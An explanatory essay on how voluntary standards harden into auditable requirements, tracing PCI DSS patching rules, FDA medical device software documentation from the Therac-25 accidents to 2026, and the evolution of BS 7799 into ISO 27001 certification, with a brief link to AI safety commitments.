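# How voluntary technical standards turn into required evidence: cybersecurity, medical device software and AI safety

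## Principles, rules and the evidence an auditor asks for

A technical standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations for building, running or testing something. Many standards begin as advice that organisations may ignore. Over successive revisions, some come to require particular artifacts, which are documents, logs, test results or other records that an outsider can ask to see. An organisation that cannot produce them may lose a contract, a market or a court case. Hardening is the change from a broad aim to a requirement for particular artifacts, with a consequence for lacking them.

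Four frameworks have revision histories long enough to study whether they hardened and, if so, how. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for decades advised makers of medical devices on the software inside them. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, began as a British code of practice. Businesses that handle payment cards work to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary advice. These histories also matter for AI, because developers of the most capable models adopted many of their safety practices as voluntary commitments. It is an open question whether the same pattern will carry over to them, but *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) already recommends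 that regulators in this field start with principles and probably move towards rules.

### Principles and rules

A principle states an aim, such as treating customers fairly or keeping systems secure, and leaves the means to the organisation. A rule states a particular act to do or avoid, such as keeping logs for a year. Lawyers draw much the same distinction, but they use "standard" for roughly what regulators call a principle, which can confuse engineers who read legal writing. The duty to take reasonable care is a standard in the legal sense. PCI DSS, which is a standard in the engineering sense, consists mostly of rules.

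Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished legal rules from legal standards by timing. Lawmakers set a rule's content before anyone acts, while a judge or other adjudicator sets a standard's content afterwards, when deciding whether past conduct met it. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because the driver learns for certain what counted as unreasonable only in court. Rules cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, again separated when a law gets its content from how finely it distinguishes between kinds of conduct. A rule can be as crude as a single speed limit for every road, while a judge applying a standard can weigh twenty circumstances. An organisation audited under a principle may therefore find out what records it should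 have kept only when somebody asks for them.

In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black sorted requirements into three types by their wording, with examples from securities trading. A "bright line" rule might require a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. A principle would require the firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. A detailed rule would keep the one-day limit and add definitions of "customer" and "order" and a list of exceptions. The bright line is easy to check, but a firm can evade it by bundling small orders into a large one. The detailed rule can fit its purpose better, but every added condition opens new gaps. A principle is harder to evade, though the firm and its regulator may disagree about what it requires. Black also argued that precision does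 not bring certainty, at least past a certain point. In her view, certainty comes from the regulator, the firm and any tribunal sharing an understanding of what the words mean.

Black describes a case that shows how much force a principle can have when a regulator is willing to use it. In 2005 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits. Five traders in its London office had sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion of them at lower prices. No rule forbade the strategy, because nobody had foreseen it. The Authority relied on two general principles, one about due care and one about responsible organisation and risk management. In Kaplow's terms, it determined the content of those principles only after the traders had acted.

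Black identified seven paradoxes in regulation by principle, and several describe how a principle can come to work like a detailed rule while its text stays the same. Officials settle on exact readings of vague words. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not fix how much of a company's stock had to be available to the public, but the Exchange used a rule of thumb of at least 10%. Regulators issue so many speeches and papers about a principle that firms search each one for new demands. Firms that could comply in their own way end up complying alike, partly because they fear guessing wrong and partly because the same consultants sell similar systems to all of them. Black offered this last point as a reasonable guess, since nobody had yet studied it in detail. Enforcement can do the most damage to regulation by principle. A principle nobody enforces has no credibility,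 but if a regulator punishes every breach, firms will demand exact rules to protect themselves, and the regime will turn into a set of detailed requirements.

The remaining paradoxes concern the firm's conduct and its relations with the regulator. Judgement calls can overload a weak compliance department. Firms may treat a breach as just another risk to weigh. Regulation by principle works only if firms and regulators already have some of the trust in each other that its supporters hope it will create. Black was writing about British finance as the 2008 crisis unfolded, and *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) traces the approach's later decline there.

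### Who writes standards, and what makes them binding

Government agencies, committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and industry councils all write standards. ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment, for instance, prepared the current vocabulary for audits and certificates (ISO, 2020). The most important industry council here is the PCI Security Standards Council, which the large card companies set up. ISO and the Council have no legal power to compel anyone, while agencies often do but may choose not to use it.

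The FDA usually publishes guidance on how to satisfy a law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019) defines guidance as a document that describes the agency's interpretation of, or policy on, a regulatory issue. Guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, and the FDA tells companies that they may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations, which are binding. A company that doesn't follow the guidance therefore has to show in some other way that its product complies.

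A voluntary standard becomes binding when somebody with power over an organisation adopts it. A legislature can copy the standard's requirements into a statute or refer to the standard by name. It can also offer a safe harbour, a legal protection for organisations that follow a named standard. The standard then remains optional, but organisations that ignore it give up the protection.

Contracts make PCI DSS binding. The PCI Security Standards Council lets the organisations that run compliance programmes, such as the card brands and the acquirers (the banks that process card payments for merchants), decide who must comply and who must prove it. Procurement works in a similar way. A ministry or a large company refuses to buy from suppliers without a certain certificate, so suppliers who want the business get one.

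The remaining route is through the courts. A judge may treat a well-known standard as a measure of reasonable care, or a series of decisions may add detail to a vague text. European competition law developed in the second way, according to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). The original treaty articles were mostly imprecise, and over the years the European courts, together with new regulations, built a large body of law on them.

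Whoever imposes the standard will want evidence, usually a signed statement. An attestation is a statement that an organisation has been shown to meet specified requirements. It can come from the organisation itself or from an assessor, the person or firm that checks organisations against the standard. Such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, according to the entry for *attestation* (2013) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Certification is attestation by an independent body. *What is certification?* (2021), from the now defunct International Accreditation Forum (IAF), gives the ISO 27001 programme as one example.

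### Four scales of hardening

Abbott and colleagues compare treaties by how strongly they bind, how precise they are, and how far they give third parties authority to interpret and apply them. Each of these is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but its language was mostly general. The Montreal Protocol, two years later, was binding and precise but gave third parties little authority to apply it. Their classification places technical standards among the texts that are precise but not binding.

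Audited standards need a further distinction between what an organisation must do and what it must show, because the two can differ. The question of third-party authority also narrows to who does the checking.

| Scale | Soft end | Hard end |
|---|---|---|
| How specific the requirement is | An aim | A named act, often with a deadline |
| How specific the required evidence is | The organisation chooses what to show | The text names the records and the steps an assessor takes with them |
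| How binding it is | Advice | A duty in law or contract, with a penalty |
| Who checks | Nobody, or the organisation itself | An independent assessor or a government inspector |

Some PCI DSS requirements have become binding without becoming more specific. Requirement 6.3.2, for example, obliges organisations to keep an inventory of their custom software and the third-party components in it. The Council published it as a future-dated requirement, which made it a best practice until 31 March 2025 and mandatory afterwards. Its wording and tests did not change when it became mandatory.

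In June 2024, by contrast, the Council loosened a requirement. The previous version had applied a one-month deadline for security updates to more than critical flaws, and the Council went back to the older wording, which covered critical flaws only, as it explained in *Just Published*. The requirement was as binding as before, and who assessed it did not change. Under the same standard, some merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire, while others undergo an assessor's review.

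Replacing a rule with a principle can increase the evidence an organisation must produce. Since version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the PCI Security Standards Council has offered a "customized approach", which lets an organisation use its own methods to meet the stated objective of most requirements. The assessor must then design tests for those methods, and the Council warns that this approach takes more documentation and effort than the ordinary route.

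Abbott and colleagues took no position on whether international rules harden over time, and they deliberately left the effects of rules out of their definition. Likewise, a technical standard could reach the hard end of all four scales without reducing harm, so any claim that it reduced harm needs separate evidence.

### One requirement, from aim to sample

Software makers regularly release updates, or patches, to repair flaws in their products. Attackers can use a flaw against anyone who has not yet installed the patch. Protecting systems against known flaws is therefore an obvious requirement for a security standard, and Requirement 6.3.3 of PCI DSS includes it in nearly every form, from the general principle to the records an auditor examines.

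The principle appears as the requirement's objective: "System components cannot be compromised via the exploitation of a known vulnerability." A retailer could satisfy this by patching its servers, switching off the faulty service or cutting the affected machine off from the network. An assessor with only this sentence would struggle to know what evidence to request.

A control is a single safeguard, in this case installing security patches. The control alone doesn't specify how often to patch, so a retailer that patched once a year could still claim to be doing it. The rule adds a deadline by requiring organisations to install patches for critical flaws within one month of release. For other flaws, the rule still works like a principle, because each organisation sets an appropriate deadline based on its own risk assessment. The Council's accompanying advice gives 60 days for high-risk flaws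 and 90 for the rest as an example.

The deadline also leaves some room for judgement, because the organisation itself decides which flaws are critical. The Council's *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities* confirms that an organisation need not accept an outside body's ranking and may weigh the flaw against its own environment. A retailer short of staff could rank an awkward flaw as high-risk rather than critical and gain another month, which is the sort of manoeuvre Black expected around bright lines. The standard limits this by requiring rankings to follow industry best practice and consider potential impact, and the assessor also examines the ranking process.

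Testing procedures are the steps an assessor must take to decide whether an organisation meets a requirement. In PCI DSS they use three methods: examining documents and data, observing people or systems at work, and interviewing staff. Requirement 6.3.3 has two procedures, both based on examination. In one, the assessor reads the organisation's policies to verify that it has a process for patching on time. One such policy, Stanford University IT's *Security Patch Management Installation Policy*, commits the university to installing critical patches within one month of release and others within, for example, three months, in words very close to those of the standard. In the other procedure, the assessor looks at the machines and compares the list of installed patches with the latest releases. A policy is easy to write and proves only an intention, so the list of installed patches, which is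 much harder to fake across a whole network, is better evidence.

Suppose the retailer has 300 servers running two operating systems, some serving web pages and others holding databases. The assessor may test a sample, but must choose it without the retailer's influence and include every operating system, version and function. The sample must be larger if the retailer has no standard patching process, and the assessor must record the reasons for its size. Next year's sample must be different. The retailer must still patch all 300 servers. If it ranked a flaw as critical but installed a patch released on 3 March on a sampled server only on 20 April, it missed the deadline for that server.

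A retailer may be unable to patch some machines, perhaps because a patch would break old payment software. It may then use a compensating control, another safeguard that sufficiently reduces the risk, if it documents a legitimate technical or business constraint. The retailer must document the control every year, and the assessor must review it and include it with the Report on Compliance, the full account of the assessment.

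That report is usually confidential because it describes the organisation's defences. The Council does not regard the accompanying Attestation of Compliance as sensitive, and it expects companies that handle card data for others to share theirs with customers. For this requirement, a customer who receives the form can infer that an assessor was satisfied with the patching policy and with the patches on the sampled machines. The form gives no assurance about flaws that nobody has yet reported.

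## 1985 to 2026: the documents the FDA asks for about medical device software

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had fitted earlier models with hardware interlocks, devices that block the beam when a part is out of position, but left many of those checks to software on the Therac-25. There was no official investigation, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from FDA memos, lawsuits and letters.

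In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the slip, changed it to "e" for electrons and started the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the prescription. She pressed the key to proceed, as she often had. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. The fault appeared only when an operator edited the prescription within a narrow span of time. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but its interlocks had prevented injuries.

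The FDA then had to judge, with little evidence, whether AECL's corrections worked. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justification. In 1986 an FDA reviewer complained that software specifications and a test plan were missing, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*. In February 1987 a senior FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. A few weeks later AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested its changes without documenting the tests, and that two outside experts, whom he could not name, had reviewed the software. When AECL did send test data, an FDA reviewer noticed that they showed the opposite of what AECL intended, because a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

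A reviewer can catch that sort of mistake only if there is a form to read. Running the machine would not have been enough to find it, since the factory and the hospitals had used Therac-25s for thousands of hours without trouble. Besides paperwork, the FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable that positions the beam equipment. Leveson and Turner also warned that companies may stop investing in safety once they feel that following a standard fulfills their duty.

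### From a reviewer's guide to a rule on design, 1991 to 2002

Most new devices reach the American market through premarket notification, called a 510(k) after a section of the device law. The maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In the late 1980s GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted roughly 36,000 devices and modifications that had come to market after FDA review since 1976, and 94% had taken this route. The rest went through premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness. In both cases, FDA staff base their decision on the documents submitted to them.

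In 1991 the FDA issued a guide for its own reviewers on computer-controlled devices in 510(k) submissions, and gave a copy to anyone who asked. *FDA-HIMA Conference on Regulation of Software* (Horn, 1991) summarises how the system was explained to manufacturers that October. Reviewers sorted devices into minor, moderate and major risk. For a minor device, such as a urine flow meter made up of a funnel, flask, scale and computer, they would probably accept a detailed development plan and defensible methods. For a major one, such as a pacemaker programmer, they examined all the validation results and demanded a thorough hazard analysis. The FDA endorsed no method and guaranteed nothing in advance, so it could accept new techniques but could also challenge manufacturers at any point.

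In October 1996 the FDA revised its legally binding manufacturing regulation. From June 1997 the new version covered design for the first time, for all devices in the two higher risk classes (II and III) and some in the lowest. Section 820.30, on design controls, required makers to keep procedures for validating a design, including "software validation and risk analysis, where appropriate". A named person had to approve, sign and date the design requirements. Makers also had to compile a design history file, the records showing that they had developed the device according to plan. The regulation required these documents but left their contents largely to the maker.

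The FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (1998) replaced the 1991 guide after both manufacturers and reviewers had asked for something clearer. It included a table of the documents to submit for each of three "levels of concern", which were estimates of how badly the device could injure someone. The FDA also ruled out the kind of probability calculation AECL had relied on, because software faults are systematic and ordinary statistics can't give their probability. Manufacturers were to assume that the failure would occur and consider only how severe the harm would be.

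*General Principles of Software Validation*, which the FDA finished in 2002, advised manufacturers and FDA inspectors on how to manage validation, the work of showing with objective evidence that software meets users' needs. An inspector at the factory can ask for documents that the manufacturer did not include in its submission to FDA reviewers.

### The 2005 guidance

The FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) stood for 18 years. It kept the three levels and the practice of choosing between them by a series of questions, but it added questions about blood banks, drugs and accessories. A device was likely to be Major if the answer to any one of these was yes:

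1. Is it blood establishment software, which blood banks use to decide who may donate and which blood to release?
2. Is it meant for use with a drug or biological product?
3. Is it an accessory to a device that is itself Major?
4. Could a failure kill or seriously injure a patient or user?

The FDA gave five examples for the fourth question, which had been its screening questions in 1998: software that sustains life, controls harmful energy, controls treatment, supplies a diagnosis that directly drives treatment, or monitors vital signs and sounds alarms. A device with a "no" to all four questions was likely to be Moderate if it was an accessory to a Moderate device, if a failure could cause a minor injury, or if a malfunction could lead to a wrong diagnosis or delayed care that would probably cause a minor injury. Otherwise it was Minor. Makers had to answer as though they had added no safeguards,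 so a safeguard such as an alarm could not lower a device's level.

The level then determined what to submit. Unit tests check single pieces of the program, integration tests check pieces working together, and system tests check the whole program.

| Document | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of concern, with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
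| Hazard analysis: each hazard, its severity and the safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements specification: what the software must do | Summary of functions | Complete | Complete |
| Architecture chart: how the parts fit together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Design specification: how the software meets each requirement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Traceability analysis: links from requirements and hazards to tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
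| Development environment | No | Summary | Summary, list of control documents, and plans for managing changes and maintenance |
| Testing | Functional test plan, pass criteria and results | Account of testing at all three levels, plus the system test protocol and results | Protocols and results at all three levels |
| Revision history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List of unresolved faults, with their effect on safety | No | Yes | Yes |

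Since 1998, the FDA had added a traceability analysis and a revision history to the documents it asked for with Minor devices, and it had dropped an architecture chart. It had reason to care about revisions, because it believed that most software problems in the field arose in devices whose software had changed after review.

An infusion pump, which delivers measured amounts of fluid or medicine into a patient, shows how the documents relate to each other. Its software controls treatment and a wrong rate could kill, so its level of concern was Major. Suppose a nurse tries to enter 10 millilitres an hour, but the keypad registers the zero twice and the pump delivers 100. The hazard analysis would list the severity (death), the cause (a repeated keystroke) and the safeguard (a maximum rate for each drug). The requirements specification would state that the pump must refuse any rate above the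 maximum. The design specification would describe which part of the program checks the rate against the maximum, and when.

One row of the traceability analysis, usually a large matrix, would link that hazard to its requirement, the relevant part of the design and its tests. A reviewer could follow the row to a system test in which somebody entered 100 for a drug with a limit of 50, and check whether the pump refused. An empty test cell would mean that the maker had promised a safeguard and never tested it. If the maker knew of a remaining fault, such as a clock that drifts by a minute a month, it had to list the fault and explain why it would not harm anyone. The revision history would end with the version on sale and note any difference from the version tested.

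### How advice binds

All of this was guidance, so makers could satisfy the law in another way. But a maker cannot sell a device that needs clearance until the FDA clears it, and the guidance fills gaps in the binding rules. For instance, a regulation on 510(k)s requires supporting data, and in 2005 the FDA wrote that it may treat the recommended software documents as such data.

Much of the enforcement comes through delay. If a document is missing, the reviewer can request additional information, which stops the review clock until the maker answers. A maker that takes more than 180 days has to start again. The FDA said it issued the 1998 guidance partly in the hope of receiving more complete files and sending fewer requests, which took up time on both sides.

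The FDA can also reject a file before reviewing its substance. Under a policy revised at the end of 2012, staff compared each 510(k) with a checklist in the first 15 days and could refuse to accept it. For software, the checklist required a level of concern and the documents due at that level. Since 1 October 2023, makers have had to file 510(k)s, with some exemptions, through an electronic form called eSTAR. Officials explained in the FDA's public webinar *Final Guidance* (2023) that one version of the form followed the 2005 guidance, and that in its replacement makers pick a level from the 2023 guidance. The form is therefore compulsory even though the guidance it is based on remains legally optional.

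The questions at that webinar support Black's observation that firms search a regulator's words for new demands. One participant pointed to a phrase about tracing test cases to source code and said many people were worried about it. An official replied that the FDA does not review source code in a submission and wants to see tests linked to requirements. Another participant asked whether makers still had to give a date for fixing each known fault. Officials suggested including one where possible, although the written guidance does not list it.

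### Two levels in place of three

In June 2023 the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* replaced the three levels of concern with two documentation levels, Enhanced and Basic. Enhanced applies where a software failure could present a "probable risk of death or serious injury", again assessed before any safeguards. Basic applies to everything else. The word "probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks, which the 2005 test did not. Officials at the webinar expected Major devices to become Enhanced and many Moderate ones to become Basic.

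| Document | Basic | Enhanced | Change since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, with reasons | Yes | Yes | None of substance |
| Software description | Yes | Yes | New questions on the data and possible biases behind machine-learning models |
| Risk management file | Plan, assessment and report | Same | More for everyone; the hazard analysis was a single table |
| Requirements specification | Complete | Complete | More for Minor |
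| Architecture diagrams | Yes | Yes | More for Minor |
| Design specification | Keep on file | Submit | Less for Moderate |
| Traceability analysis | No separate document | No separate document | Less for everyone |
| Development and maintenance practices | Summary | Summary and full plans | More for Minor; Major loses the list of control documents |
| Testing | Account of all three levels, plus system protocol and report | Adds all unit and integration protocols and reports | More for Minor |
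| Version history | Yes | Yes | Now follows the versions tested |
| Unresolved faults | List, with reasons for not fixing each | Same | More for Minor |

The minimum documentation rose most for the simplest devices. If the maker of the urine flow device from 1991 applied today, it would probably file at the Basic level, which requires a complete requirements specification, architecture diagrams, a summary of development practices and a list of known faults. In 2005, when the device would have been rated Minor, the FDA would have asked for none of these except a summary of the requirements. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, concluded that the FDA no longer allows the lightest class of documentation in IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software.

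Makers of many Moderate devices no longer have to submit a design specification. An electric breast pump is a likely example. The FDA lists it as Basic, but under the old questions a failure to control suction might well have counted as a risk of minor injury, which would have made the pump Moderate. But makers at the Basic level must now report what they changed after a failed test and show that the change worked, which the FDA previously asked for only for Major devices. They must also still write the design specification and keep it in the design history file, where an inspector can see it and a reviewer can request it.

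Makers also don't have to submit the traceability matrix, partly because it fits poorly with the tools programmers now use, but they must still do the analysis. Reviewers look for the links in the risk management file instead. For the infusion pump, which the FDA lists as needing Enhanced documentation, the entry for a wrong infusion rate would give the reference numbers of the related requirement, design item and tests. If links are missing, the reviewer can ask for more information.

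Little changed for the riskiest devices. The 2005 text was ambiguous about unit and integration tests, asking for the protocols in one place and for examples in another. The FDA now asks for all of them. The FDA also presumes that Class III devices and products combined with a drug belong at the Enhanced level, but makers can argue otherwise. One of its own examples, a Class III sensor implanted in the pulmonary artery, is at the Basic level because the danger comes from the implant, not the software. In 2005, being combined with a drug was enough to make a device Major, and class played no part.

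A maker can now also submit a signed declaration that it conforms to specified clauses of IEC 62304 in place of its development and maintenance documents, which gives the reviewer less detailed evidence on those subjects. Other requirements came from outside the guidance. Section 524B, which Congress added to the device law in December 2022, requires makers of internet-connected devices to supply a software bill of materials, a list of the software's components.

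### Less paper in the factory, and an ISO standard in the regulation

Device makers also use software to run their factories and quality records, and the manufacturing regulation long required them to validate this software "according to an established protocol" and document the results. Inspectors could read such duties broadly. Horn described a drug maker, subject to similar rules, that received violation notices over an office computer running a statistics package. The package did not control manufacturing or determine quality, but the notices cited faults including irregular backups and no written procedure for managing disk space.

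The FDA drafted *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* in September 2022 and finalized it in September 2025 to reduce that burden. The maker first identifies what the software is for, then asks whether its failure could foreseeably compromise the safety of a device. If so, testers follow written scripts and keep detailed records. If not, they may explore the software without a script and write a short record of the intended use, the risk, what they tested, any problems and their conclusion, with a name and date. A spreadsheet that charts complaints therefore needs far less documentation than a program that decides whether a batch passes inspection. The guidance replaces the part of *General Principles of Software Validation* that dealt with such tools. It does not change what makers submit about the software inside a device.

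The regulation changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA replaced most of its text with a reference to ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management at device makers. This made a voluntary standard part of American law. The FDA judged the two sets of requirements substantially similar when taken as a whole. The phrase "design controls" disappeared, and the ISO standard's clause on design and development replaced section 820.30. The FDA kept its 2023 software guidance in force and added a cover note explaining why the old terms remain.

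This change adopted international wording more than it loosened the rules. ISO 13485 does require makers to match their effort in validating factory software to the risk, which agrees with the 2025 guidance. The new regulation also dropped an exception that had kept a company's internal audit reports and management reviews out of routine FDA inspections.

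## 1995 to 2025: how a British security code became the ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 13485 entered American law because the FDA, which already controlled the market for medical devices, adopted it. No agency had comparable power over how companies in general protect their information, and in the early 1990s Britain's Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) tried advice instead. It worked on a practical guide with the British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes the country's national standards, and seven large companies. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) lists them as BOC, BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank, Nationwide Building Society, Shell and Unilever. The guide, a code of practice, covered safeguards such as virus protection, staff training and the reporting of security incidents.

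Even the government did not bind itself to the code. In December 1993 an MP asked ministers whether they had written the code into their contracts with computer suppliers. According to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, the DTI replied that it had welcomed the code as a practical guide but that its tenders followed central government's own standards. The Home Office pointed to the government's own security policy.

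### From "should" to "shall"

BSI published the code as a British Standard, BS 7799, on 15 February 1995. A code of practice makes recommendations, which British standards express with the word "should". An auditor can't fail an organisation for not following a recommendation, so certification needed a text made of requirements, expressed with "shall". BSI published that text on 15 February 1998 as Part 2 of BS 7799, and the code became Part 1.

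Part 2 specified an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation finds its security risks, deals with them and checks the results. The first edition already had sections on documentation, document control and records, according to the contents list in Intertek Inform's *Information security management Specification for information security management systems* (1998). By the time BSI published a later edition, *Information security management systems* (2002), the controls from Part 1 were in Annex A. Organisations had to select appropriate controls and justify the selection from their risk assessment.

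BSI's catalogue dates Part 2, the specification *Information security management* (1998), exactly three years after the code, *Information security management* (1995). Secondary accounts often get this wrong. Humphries (2024), in *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, puts Part 2 in 1997 and gives it the code's title, despite leading the ISO group responsible for the standard. Others date it to 2002, the year of its third edition. The code's move to ISO causes similar confusion, because ISO adopted it in 2000 but the British edition, *Information technology. Code of practice for information security management* (2001), came out the following February.

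| | First published | Revised in Britain | Became an international standard | Name today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code (Part 1) | 15 February 1995 | May 1999 | 2000, as ISO/IEC 17799 | ISO/IEC 27002, since 2007 |
| The specification (Part 2) | 15 February 1998 | May 1999 and September 2002 | 15 October 2005 | ISO/IEC 27001 |

### The stricter certificate failed

Part 2 gave auditors something to test, but organisations still needed a reason to pay for the test. In *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme*, Silva, Hsu and colleagues (2016) reconstructed what happened from documents and 14 interviews. The DTI backed two certificates for the same text. For the ordinary one, the national accreditation service approved certification firms, which sent their own staff as auditors. For the other, c:cure, launched in April 1998, every auditor also had to pass a personal assessment.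 The DTI allocated £1 million to c:cure and expected buyers to prefer it because it was more rigorous.

A former head of the DTI's security policy group recalled that the scheme's target was 20 to 30 certificates in the first year and 60 in the second. By July 2000 it had issued ten, and its steering committee closed it that October. Only eleven people were qualified as auditors at any grade in November 1999. One consultant recalled an interviewer from quality auditing who could not understand why a security contract would forbid naming the client. The two certificates confused customers, and the ordinary one was cheaper.

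Many large companies wanted neither certificate. One bank's security chief explained that the bank's contracts already required partners to match BS 7799 or an equivalent, and gave the bank the right to audit them. In a 1998 survey of 1,000 British organisations, a quarter had heard of the standard and 5% planned to seek certification. Silva and colleagues conjecture that a regulation supporting c:cure would have led to wide adoption. They may be right, but one failed scheme can't establish that, and a cheaper rival explains much of the failure. The ordinary certificate survived. The internet bank Smile was the first organisation to hold one through BSI, whose clients by 2002 also included Vodafone and the LINK cash machine network.

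### How an organisation gets certified

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) based ISO/IEC 27001:2005 closely on the 2002 edition of Part 2, and the steps to a certificate have stayed broadly the same since. The example here is again the retailer with 300 servers. The first four steps follow the text of ISO (2013), which the current edition largely keeps.

1. The retailer sets the scope, which may be the whole company or a single data centre, and writes it down.
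2. It assesses its risks. It decides how much risk it will accept, then identifies what could go wrong with the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information within the scope. It names an owner for each risk, estimates the consequences and likelihood, and ranks the results.
3. It treats the risks. It can apply controls, accept a risk, avoid it by giving up the activity, or transfer it to an insurer or supplier. Once it has chosen controls, it compares them with Annex A in case it missed any, and the risk owners approve the plan and whatever risk remains.
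4. It produces a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reason for each, whether each is in place, and the reason for leaving out anything in Annex A.
5. It runs the system for a while, audits itself, and has senior managers review the results.
6. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents (stage 1), then visits to see whether staff do what the documents describe (stage 2). If the auditor is satisfied, the body issues a certificate.
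7. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for shorter surveillance visits, normally once a year, and reassess the system before renewing the certificate.

BSI described the same cycle in 2002: a desk review, an on-site assessment, a three-year certificate and routine visits in between.

This is a management-system audit, so the auditor mainly judges whether the retailer manages its risks in the required way. The retailer's managers decide which controls it needs. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27001*, a specialist's reference page on the standard, gives the example of managers who accept the risk of malware and install no antivirus software. An auditor may well challenge them, but if their analysis is sound, the lack of antivirus software alone does not justify refusing the certificate.

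BSI's *ISO/IEC 27001 Mapping guide* explains that an Annex A control becomes a requirement only when the organisation deems it applicable in its Statement of Applicability, even though Annex A uses "shall" for each control. The organisation therefore decides much of what it will be audited against, whereas under PCI DSS the card industry's council has already decided most of it.

### One control, as an auditor would check it

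A typical entry for the retailer might cover control 8.8 in the current edition, on known software flaws. Vendors sell templates for such entries. Orbiq's *ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability template* has the user record the decision, the justification, the status and the evidence, and High Table's *Statement of Applicability* (2021) adds the date of the last assessment.

| Field | The retailer's entry |
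|---|---|
| Control | 8.8, Management of technical vulnerabilities |
| Applicable | Yes |
| Justification | Risk 14: an attacker steals customer records through a known flaw in a web server. The contract with the retailer's bank also requires patching. |
| Implemented | Yes, on all 300 servers |
| Evidence | Patching procedure, monthly scan reports, installation records, list of approved exceptions |
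| Last assessed | 12 January |

ISO does not require the last two fields. Its instructions for the whole document are one short list item, which SecAware's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022) calls "a very succinct specification for such an important document". Even so, an auditor needs evidence to examine and would not accept an entry without it.

The auditor would probably start with the justification and look for risk 14 in the risk assessment. If it isn't there, nothing supports the entry. The auditor would then read the procedure to see what the retailer promised, and check the records of a few servers to see whether it kept the promise. The auditor might also ask who approved each exception, and whether that person owns the risk.

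The server in the PCI DSS example missed the deadline because the retailer installed a critical patch 48 days after its release. The ISO control sets no deadline, so the result depends on the retailer's own procedure. If the procedure allows 60 days, the server complies, although the auditor may ask how 60 days fits the seriousness of risk 14. If it promises 30 days, the auditor can record a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, and the retailer must correct it and deal with the cause. A company can therefore do worse in the audit by missing its own strict deadline than by meeting a lax one.

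The retailer must also justify each control it leaves out. It might exclude the control on secure coding because it buys all its software. The auditor could test that by asking whether any staff write programs, including small scripts that connect systems. ISO's *Information technology* (2005), the first edition of ISO 27001, says that justifying exclusions provides a "cross-check that no controls have been inadvertently omitted".

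Customers request the Statement of Applicability more than any other document except the certificate, according to High Table's *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability*. SAP, the business software company, publishes one for its IT services. A customer who sees only the certificate may not know which controls the supplier left out. The certificate's scope matters just as much, since a certificate for one department gives no assurance about other departments.

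### Three editions and a stable set of documents

| | 2005 | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in Annex A | 133 in 11 groups | 114 in 14 groups | 93 in 4 groups |
| Risk assessment | Own choice of method, but it must identify assets, threats, vulnerabilities and impacts | Any process with consistent, valid and comparable results | As in 2013 |
| Choice of controls | Select from Annex A and add others if needed | Take from any source, then check against Annex A | As in 2013 |
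| Documents and records | Nine listed items, one of which covers all the required records | Fourteen items, spread through the clauses | The same fourteen |
| Procedures that must be in writing | Document control, internal audits, corrective action, preventive action | None by name | None by name |
| Statement of Applicability | Required | Required | Required |

The control counts come from *ISO 27001*, a history of the standard by the consultancy 27kay. Some documents refer to a 2017 edition, but Secureframe's *The History of ISO 27001* explains that this was only the European adoption of the 2013 text.

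The 2005 edition required organisations to identify their risks in a set order. The retailer would have listed its web server as an asset and named the server's owner, then identified a threat (a thief), a vulnerability (an unpatched flaw) and the impact of losing the data. Repeating this for 300 servers and every laptop could produce a very long list. Since 2013 the retailer has been able to start from events instead, such as a criminal publishing the customer database, and work out how each could happen. It must still name an owner for every risk, and repeated assessments must give comparable results.

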